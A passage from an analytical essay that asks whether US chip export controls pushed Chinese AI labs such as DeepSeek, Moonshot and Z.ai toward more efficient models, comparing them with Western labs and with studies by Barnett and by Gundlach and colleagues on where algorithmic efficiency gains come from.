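The number of hours is low mostly because the model is sparse. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained in 16-bit precision on H100s, allow a rough comparison.

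| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 15.6 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) |
| FLOP per second per chip | About 370 trillion | About 340 trillion |

V3 used one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's model, almost entirely because its training took one-tenth as many FLOP. Each of DeepSeek's chips did only about 7 per cent more computation per hour than Meta's, even though 8-bit arithmetic should in theory run twice as fast. The 8-bit training and clever scheduling seem mainly to have offset the slow links and the extra traffic between experts. That was an achievement, but it only brought DeepSeek roughly level with Meta in computation per chip-hour.

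The $5.576 million excludes all the earlier experiments. In one of them, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training at the scale of V2, which required a 16-bit run for comparison. If each run used a trillion tokens, the two together took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 per cent of what V3 needed. The $5.576 million also excludes salaries, data and the cost of training a model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster, so the rental price is a convention for valuing chip time and doesn't show what the company spent.

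DeepSeek's total number of chips is much less certain. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up much of the rest. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check these numbers. If they are right, the H800s and H100s alone could have supplied 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's official training run would have used 1.6 per cent of that. DeepSeek would still have had far less computing power than the American leaders, but it would have had plenty for experiments.

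Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. This supports the view that the controls affected the size of DeepSeek's training cluster as well as the speed of its links. It doesn't refute SemiAnalysis, because DeepSeek may have had more chips outside that network.

According to the same paper, the team saved compute on experiments by testing each technique extensively on small models, doing minimal tuning at large scale, and then putting everything into a single full training run. Economic theory predicts this substitution of careful work for compute.

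### Cheaper long texts, from V3.2 to V4.1-Flash

In its later models, DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the computation needed for long texts. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a sparse attention method that avoids most of these comparisons. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The model then applies its full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one earlier token in 64. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it needs much less computation because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

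DeepSeek added this mechanism to an existing model instead of training a new one. It first trained the indexer to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 per cent as many as V3's pretraining used. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and was cheaper to run on long texts. DeepSeek measured those costs on the H800s it was using to serve customers, two years after the US barred further sales of that chip to China.

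The paper also reports limits to these savings. V3.2 has narrower world knowledge than leading closed models, which DeepSeek attributes to "fewer total training FLOPs" and plans to fix with more pretraining compute. V3.2 also tends to use more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce work of the same quality. On programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, it used about 42,000 tokens per problem against Gemini's 22,000 and still had a lower rating. The extra tokens offset part of the savings on each token.

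V4 goes further by shrinking the cache itself. In some layers, it merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one and uses the indexer to choose among the merged entries. In others, it merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and attends to all the merged entries. The two kinds of layer alternate through most of the model. V4 also keeps full entries for the latest 128 tokens to preserve the detail of recent text.

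*DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache, at one million tokens, at about 2 per cent of the size of a common design's. The common design stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. A merged entry in V4 takes about 576 bytes, which is 144 bytes per token when four tokens share it and 4.5 bytes when 128 do. The average of the two is about 74 bytes, or 1.8 per cent of 4,096, and the indexer's records add a little more. The comparison somewhat overstates V4's improvement, since DeepSeek had already abandoned the common design. V4-Pro, the larger of two V4 models, needs 10 per cent of V3.2's cache and 27 per cent of its computation per token.

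Later in 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cut the main cache to 890 bytes per token for the whole model, 79 times less than V3's. Several layers now share one set of cache entries, stored as 4-bit numbers. Most of the prompt now goes through only the lower 20 of the model's 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their keys and values from the output of the lower half. This nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt, which matters for software agents that read far more text than they write.

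High-bandwidth memory was under export control by this time, so a smaller cache saved an input that China had trouble buying. DeepSeek gives a more general reason for shrinking the cache, which is that agents with long histories use up memory and storage. DeepSeek also drew on international work. The idea of letting upper layers reuse what lower ones have stored came from YOCO, a design by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere. V4 combines its compressed entries with Shazeer's 2019 method and uses a technique for stabilising training that DeepSeek credits to OpenAI.

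These models also show how much compute still matters within one lab. By the six-FLOP rule, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, three times as much as V3, and the smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The two V4 models share most of their methods and trained on similar amounts of text. In DeepSeek's tests of the pretrained models, V4-Pro scored 55 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while V4-Flash scored 30, barely above V3.2's 28. But DeepSeek says the pretrained version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, and by the same rule it took less than half the compute. It also trained on more text and has an added memory component with 196 billion parameters.

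### The attempt to switch to Huawei

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems and never completed a successful training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and released the model later than planned.

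If the report is accurate, it shows that ingenuity can overcome a shortage only up to a point. The H800 was a slightly weakened version of a familiar chip and ran Nvidia's mature software, so DeepSeek's engineers could work around its one important defect. When they moved to Ascend, they had to give up that software as well, and they lost months.

DeepSeek's publications since then leave the training hardware unclear. *DeepSeek-V4* describes tests of a new communication method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it ran ordinary inference workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. The code that DeepSeek released for the method runs on Nvidia's platform. The paper gives the tokens, batch sizes and learning rates used to train V4, but not the type of chip or the number of chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed both for V3, and without them nobody can repeat the comparison with Llama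 for V4. V4 shows that DeepSeek can make its methods work on Huawei hardware, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek has overcome the training failure.

### Inferring a cause from one case

V3 proves that a lab can train a model close to the frontier on about 2,000 chips with slow links. Its designs are evidence that the chip shortage drove innovation at DeepSeek only to the extent that the same staff would have been less likely to produce them with as many H100s as they wanted.

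By that standard, most of these design choices provide little evidence that scarce compute drove innovation. With plenty of H100s, DeepSeek would still have wanted a smaller cache and faster arithmetic, which Google and Nvidia were also working on. Avoiding tensor parallelism is much better evidence, because Zhao and colleagues tie it to the part of the chip that Nvidia had slowed. The work on hiding communication falls in between. Zhao and colleagues' account deserves some weight, but they wrote it for a computer architecture conference, where authors have good reason to present their choices as responses to hardware.

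Another explanation is that the people who later founded DeepSeek were already designing software around slow connections between chips, to save money, before the controls. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of the approach behind Fire-Flyer, High-Flyer's own computing cluster. When High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before the controls, it chose a cheaper type with slower links and wrote its own software to make up for them. The controls then made a familiar problem harder.

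US controls applied to every Chinese lab, and commentators chose DeepSeek as the example after it had succeeded. If a shortage of compute were enough to produce methods like these, other constrained labs should have found comparable ones at around the same time. If they mostly adopted DeepSeek's methods instead, its staff and their habits would explain more than the shortage does. American rivals also claim that DeepSeek trained on their models' outputs, which would help explain V3's quality but not its low cost per token.

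## Other labs, open and closed: what they built and what their staff say

The records of other Chinese labs can help separate the effects of the chip shortage from the talents of DeepSeek's staff. The records of developers outside China show which savings labs found without an embargo. Some of these developers publish their weights and can buy any chip they can afford, while others are closed and own more chips than any Chinese company.

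### Moonshot's serving system

Moonshot AI, the startup behind the Kimi chatbot, did some of its best-known efficiency work on serving users rather than on training. A chip answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decoding, so a chip that does both uses part of its capacity inefficiently.

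*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how Moonshot gave each stage its own cluster of chips and added a shared store of caches. The store uses spare capacity in the ordinary memory and disks of the same machines. When a new request begins with text that the system has already processed, such as the same long document, the system can fetch the stored cache and skip that part of the prefill. On real traffic, Mooncake let Kimi handle 75 per cent more requests, or about 43 per cent less hardware per request. The paper's larger figure, a throughput gain of up to 525 per cent, comes from simulations.

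*To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) lists two systems besides Moonshot's Mooncake that split the two stages, Splitwise and DistServe, and treats the shared cache as Mooncake's addition. Splitwise came out before Mooncake, and its designers included researchers at Microsoft, which had plenty of chips.

Mooncake's method for handling overload looks more like a product of scarcity, because a company that could add chips would need it less. Most earlier research assumed that a service would process every request. Mooncake predicts when it will be too busy to finish a request in time and rejects it before wasting compute on it.

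According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind says that Moonshot built Mooncake because it didn't have enough chips. The article calls Mooncake a training system, but Qin and colleagues describe a platform for serving Kimi's users. Even if Somaia is right about the motive, Mooncake does little to explain how Moonshot trained a model near the frontier. It could have helped training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text.

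### Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot borrowed heavily from DeepSeek for its models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a very sparse mixture of experts with latent attention similar to DeepSeek-V3's. K2 has a trillion parameters, about 50% more than V3, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, slightly fewer than V3.

Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, from V3's 128 to 64. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling the heads would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83 per cent and reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Anyone who pays for inference would want to make that trade, whether or not they are short of chips for serving.

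Moonshot trained K2 with a version of Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the usual optimiser, but at K2's scale it made attention scores grow out of control, so Moonshot added a step that limits the size of the relevant weights. *Kimi K2* presents this work as a way to get more out of a limited supply of good text, a limit that a lab with unlimited chips would also face.

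Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Three quarters of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that these layers replace the growing cache with a 128-by-128 matrix. The model updates this matrix as it reads, so doubling the length of a text only doubles the work. The matrix can't preserve everything, so one layer in four still uses DeepSeek's latent attention.

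K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and improves on V3's method of balancing load across them. V3 raises or lowers each expert's bias by a fixed step. K3 calculates the bias directly from the distribution of the router's scores, which lets it adjust faster when the load changes, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Moonshot claims that its changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. RAND's trend for the whole field, in which compute requirements halve every eight months, gives a factor of 2.8 over a year. By Moonshot's own measurement, then, a compute-constrained lab with an exceptionally good team improved at about the same rate as the field.

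K3 also uses far more compute than K2. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, so it takes about 3.3 times as much compute per training token as K2 did. If Moonshot trained both models on the same amount of text, extra compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

This was deliberate. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's argument that open developers had made rapid progress on reinforcement learning and inference-time computation but had barely increased the size of their pretrained models, and that the gap to the best closed models would keep widening unless they did. Moonshot therefore treats efficiency as a way to build a bigger model, as a compute-rich lab does.

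The bigger model was hard to serve. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, and the company had to pause new Kimi subscriptions after the launch because it lacked compute. Moonshot was short of chips in July 2026, but the shortage had not led it to build a model that was cheap to run.

### Z.ai's reused layers

Z.ai also built on DeepSeek's work. *GLM-5* (2026) credits DeepSeek's sparse attention with reducing computation enough to let Z.ai expand its model to 744 billion parameters and train it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai then reduced the computation needed for the method's indexer. *GLM 5*, the project's public code page, describes how GLM-5.2 reuses one indexer across four layers, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of one million tokens.

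GLM-5.4, which Z.ai introduced in November 2026, saves on parameters by passing each token through 28 of its layers twice. The second pass refines the results of the first. Z.ai claims that the model's 750 billion parameters perform like 2 to 3 trillion.

iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian-language news report, traces the idea to a 2018 paper on the Universal Transformer. Z.ai says that models trained from scratch in this way did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. It therefore took its finished GLM-5 model and trained it further to reuse its layers. In a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, Z.ai found a noticeable gain for about 10 per cent more training compute.

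That test does not establish the claim about GLM-5.4, which is 25 times larger. Z.ai had published neither full benchmark results nor the weights when it made the claim, so outsiders couldn't check it. Z.ai also conceded that the model tends to reason for too long. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports an early independent test in which GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, against 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. If that were typical, the extra tokens would cost far more than the smaller model saved.

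Reusing layers saves memory but not arithmetic, because the chips store those layers once and run them twice. This suits a Chinese lab that has trouble buying high-bandwidth memory. But Thinking Machines, an American startup under no embargo, used the same old technique in Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model it released within days of GLM-5.4, according to the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

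### Tencent's use of the H20

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024, is an example of a large company building a model with weaker chips and little invention. In its documentation, Tencent says it trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cite this in *Whack-a-Chip* as evidence that better software had made hardware controls futile.

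Most of the software Gupta and colleagues describe came from American companies with plenty of chips. Tencent used mixture of experts, a 16-bit number format from Google, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library that divides a model's training data structures among many chips. They compare Tencent with American university labs, which use similar techniques because they can't get enough good chips either. In both cases, scarcity encouraged people to adopt public tools, not to invent them.

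Gupta and colleagues also overstate the H20's performance. They put it at three quarters of the H100's, but RAND puts it at 6.7 times lower than the H100's, which agrees with Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic. Tencent would have needed several times as many H20s as H100s to do the same work in the same time, but it could afford them. It had also used A100s and H100s for other models, so it wasn't wholly dependent on the weaker chip.

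### Open developers outside the embargo

Hindustan Times attributes the efficiency of many open-weight models partly to US chip restrictions, and gives mixture of experts as an example. But France's Mistral, which was not subject to those restrictions, released the open-weight mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, before DeepSeek had released one. Mistral's modest budget may have been enough reason for it to seek efficiency.

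*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean open-weight model that was explicitly designed to fit a budget. Its developers had about four months and a fixed allowance of compute from a government-funded project. They calculated how many FLOP this allowed, then chose the model's size and the amount of training text to fit. The model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Like DeepSeek's V3, it uses latent attention and has 61 layers. South Korea faced no comparable chip embargo, so an ordinary budget and access to DeepSeek's papers were enough to produce a model much like DeepSeek's.

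American companies with abundant chips also made very sparse open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. It stores most of its weights in the same 4-bit format that Moonshot adopted for K3 a year later. In December 2025, Nvidia, which makes the chips that other labs are short of, described LatentMoE, an expert design for its open Nemotron 3 models. K3's experts use a version of it that Moonshot calls Stable LatentMoE.

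### Savings at the closed labs

Closed labs publish less about their methods, so most of the evidence comes from outside estimates and prices. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI, despite having some of the largest computing resources in the world, got a better return on its money from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in pretraining. The estimate excludes compute used in the experiments that led to that choice.

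Running costs fell too. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* found that each of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models offered a better trade-off between performance and cost than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its next model, Astra, took 47 per cent less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on a computer-use test (about 40 minutes, down from 75) and completed 72.6 per cent of the test, up from 65.7 per cent. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a shorter running time does not necessarily mean less compute was used.

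Independent tests support the broader claim. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Anthropic's best model at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, even though OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol.

### Cost per token and cost per task

Customers pay for every token a model uses on a task, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated the average cost per task across its Intelligence Index, a set of tests covering areas such as coding, office work and science. In July 2026, K3 cost $0.94 a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 but scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which performed about as well as K3, cost $1.80.

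The Chinese models differed far more from one another. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, compared with K3's 57, and cost $0.32 a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and cost $0.04, less than a twentieth of K3's cost. Moonshot and DeepSeek were under the same chip controls, so the controls alone can't explain why DeepSeek's model was so cheap.

Token counts explain part of K3's cost. *Kimi K3 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, by the hosting company Parasail, cites later figures from Artificial Analysis in which K3 wrote about 48,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting and Sol wrote 29,000. Output tokens cost $15 per million for K3 and, by September, $20 per million for Sol. K3's output therefore cost more per task, $0.72 compared with $0.58, despite its lower price per token. Including input, the two models cost almost the same per task, at $2.00 for K3 and $1.99 for Sol.

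Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder, so its September results are not comparable with July's. The September results can still be used to compare models with equal scores.

| Model | Weights | Index score, September 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 42 | $0.25 |
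| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 38 | $0.18 |

GLM-5.3-Flash matched the quality of Terra's work for less than a fifth of the price, but Terra was poor value even among OpenAI's models. Luna was cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash and scored four points lower. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI held most of the places on the cost-efficiency frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Z.ai and Xiaomi, another Chinese open-weight developer, held one each. OpenAI's presence there is evidence against the claim that closed labs rely on scale and neglect efficiency.

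Prices are an imperfect measure of compute. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Hindustan Times gives the example of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for which DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens and the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Nobody can undercut OpenAI on its own closed models, so their prices may include a much larger profit, which would explain some of the apparent efficiency of open models.

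K3 may be an exception. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a discount substitute for the leading models. When K3 came out, only Moonshot could serve it, and demand exceeded what its chips could handle. A high price would have helped ration its limited capacity, so K3's cost per task may overstate the computation it needed.

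### Testimony from labs and observers

People in the industry often say that scarcity drove innovation, but most of them have a stake in the answer, and some are guessing about companies they have never worked for. The most informative statements are those that go against the speaker's interest or that others can check.

SemiAnalysis had just written off Chinese labs as too short of compute when K3 came out. The model's release embarrassed the firm but didn't strictly refute its forecast, since Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and has "a noticeable gap in user experience". SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres, so its business depends on the belief that chips matter. This is a reason to discount its forecast and to take more seriously the credit that its founder, Dylan Patel, later gave Moonshot's team.

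The Decoder also quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. He works for a competitor, but the later token counts support him.

Survey evidence is broader but older. For a survey published in 2023, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what made their projects succeed, what they would prioritise with more funding, and what limited their choice of projects. On each question, more of them pointed to talent than to compute. However, most of them weren't training frontier models, and a researcher who runs small experiments may never reach the limit that Moonshot reached in July 2026.

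Leaders of Chinese labs describe the compute shortage as a handicap. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted massive amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet delivery demands. He said it was an old question whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said that the gap with the United States might be widening, even though his company had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, which gave him a reason to sound more confident.

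In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to worse model design and training methods, and another factor of two to poorer use of data.

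Liang benefits from stressing the chip shortage, because it makes DeepSeek's achievements look greater, but he gains much less from saying that Chinese methods were inferior. His estimate came two months after DeepSeek introduced latent attention and nearly two years after the first chip controls. If it was roughly right, scarcity had not yet made Chinese labs more efficient than their richer rivals, and DeepSeek, which people cite as proof that it had, was trying to catch up on efficiency as well as on chips.

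A compute shortage could keep a lab behind by making it harder to recruit. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes that Chinese labs struggle to hire researchers from the United States partly because scarce compute leaves less freedom to try new ideas. She is arguing more broadly that Americans exaggerate China's advantages in AI, which may bias her account, but economic theory also predicts that a shortage would reduce experimentation.

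## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Outside researchers have tried to measure how much compute a method saves and how much it took to find, which statements from lab leaders don't show. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added up the compute used to develop 36 published methods and found that many needed little. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed components from small models and found that the largest savings go to whoever has the most compute. Together, these results suggest that a lab with few chips can keep inventing methods but will gain less from them than a lab with more compute would.

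### Constant gains and gains that grow

A method's compute-equivalent gain can differ between small and large training runs, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute rather than a single number. If the older method uses *C* FLOP and the new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP, the gain is *f*(*C*).

Suppose method A always halves the compute a lab needs. Method B has a gain of 4 in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its gain doubles every time the run gets ten times larger.

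| Compute used with the new method | Gain from A | Gain from B | Old-method run that A matches | Old-method run that B matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 4 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 | 8 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

If a compute-constrained lab has 10²⁴ FLOP and a compute-rich lab has 10²⁵, method A keeps the rich lab ten times ahead. Method B puts it 20 times ahead, even if the constrained lab invented and published B. A researcher who tried B at 10²¹ FLOP would find that it needed twice as much compute as the old method, and would probably drop it.

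### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published unusually detailed accounts of their training. He traced each pretraining technique used in the two models to the paper that introduced it, then added up the compute for every model trained for that paper. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 80,000 times as much.

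Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation to develop. Most of these do the same arithmetic in a more convenient order or spread it over more chips, so their inventors only had to check that the arithmetic ran faster. Some of those checks needed thousands of chips, but only briefly.

Among the other methods, the compute behind each one grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and the speed of the hardware researchers used grew by a factor of 2.14. The computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If compute and hardware speed keep growing at these rates until 2028, a typical new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

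Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. About half could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. He would not have wanted this result, since he also argues that it is worth giving up some speed in AI development for safety.

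In his own table, all five of DeepSeek's methods took more compute than GPT-2, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The method for balancing load across experts took the least, at 2.8 × 10²¹, and the other four took between 8.6 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³. DeepSeek might have managed with less, because the table records the compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. But the methods people cite as products of scarcity were among the more compute-intensive in the table.

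The eight-chip result is weaker than the GPT-2 result because Barnett found no hardware figures for 13 of the 36 methods, including all five of DeepSeek's and nine of the eleven that used the most compute. The methods he could test against the hardware cap were therefore mostly ones that used less compute.

Barnett names several other gaps, and most of them make methods seem to have taken less compute to develop than they did. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. The catalogue omits methods that closed labs didn't publish, and it covers only pretraining. It also covers a period when the leading labs had plenty of compute. Barnett thinks that researchers with less would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and turn to methods that suit limited compute. That would be redirection, but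 his data can't be used to test for it.

Six of the 36 methods in the catalogue came from China, and Barnett suspects that this share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Twenty-two came from the United States alone. Seven came from academic researchers, who usually have far fewer chips than DeepSeek. These seven include AdamW, the standard optimiser, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. A shortage of compute therefore doesn't prevent important discoveries, but the catalogue contains no evidence that constrained labs make more of them.

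### Taking a small Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Changing where the model rescales the signals between its layers gave the largest reduction in compute, a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser gave a factor of 1.67 over a simpler one. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships, gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

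Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. They suggest that modern components work well together, so an old component harms a new model more than it harmed the old one. If so, multiplying the savings a lab reports for its separate methods will overstate the total.

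A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than the historical gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of hundreds of published models, found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Even with generous allowances for methods they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes larger runs. The compute savings from components added to the Transformer since 2017 showed almost no growth with scale.

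The other gain that grew with scale came from a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a lab would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this correction saves. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a notable model in 2023), and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula assumes that developers followed each rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

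Extending all these results to 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360. Because gains multiply, the shares below compare their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent. The figure for mixture of experts, a constant gain of 2, comes from other researchers' papers, because the method is hard to test in very small models.

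### From 29 million parameters to the frontier

The gains of 352 and 3,360 are extrapolated rather than measured. The largest runs in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extending the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute.

For each design, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the Transformer, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.089/0.067, or 1.33. The Transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.33, slightly more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain is 29-fold in the experiments, and extending the trend lines beyond them multiplies it by about another 50.

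Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the estimated gain greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they made the curves pass through the error measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they didn't. The curves fit the small models very closely, but that can't show that the lines stay straight beyond the tested range.

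The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolation gives the Transformer a 77-fold gain, somewhat above earlier estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. This is a useful check, but it covers less than half of the extrapolation to the compute of 2023's models on a logarithmic scale.

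In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho examined an earlier version of the study. He thought it supported the idea that gains depend on scale, but he called the extrapolation heroic. From talking to Gundlach, he also got the impression that a lack of compute had kept the experiments small. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

The ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried. The Transformer probably helps large runs more than small ones, but any particular multiplier at the frontier deserves little weight.

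### Cheap to find, most valuable at scale

Barnett counts every method equally, while Gundlach and colleagues weight methods by how much compute they save. Their results are compatible if many methods take little compute to discover and a few of them save compute mainly in large training runs. The Transformer is one such method. Its developers needed only one machine, and its advantage grew with every later increase in compute.

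Chinchilla fits less well, because Barnett's catalogue puts its experiments at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50 times the GPT-2 cap. Those experiments corrected an earlier scaling rule, which was wrong partly because OpenAI's researchers had derived it from models that were too small. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Methods like B, which look useless in small tests but work at large scale, are harder to document because researchers abandon them.

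A lab whose compute stopped growing would see much less of what people call algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach's figures and puts the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with growing compute budgets, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers.

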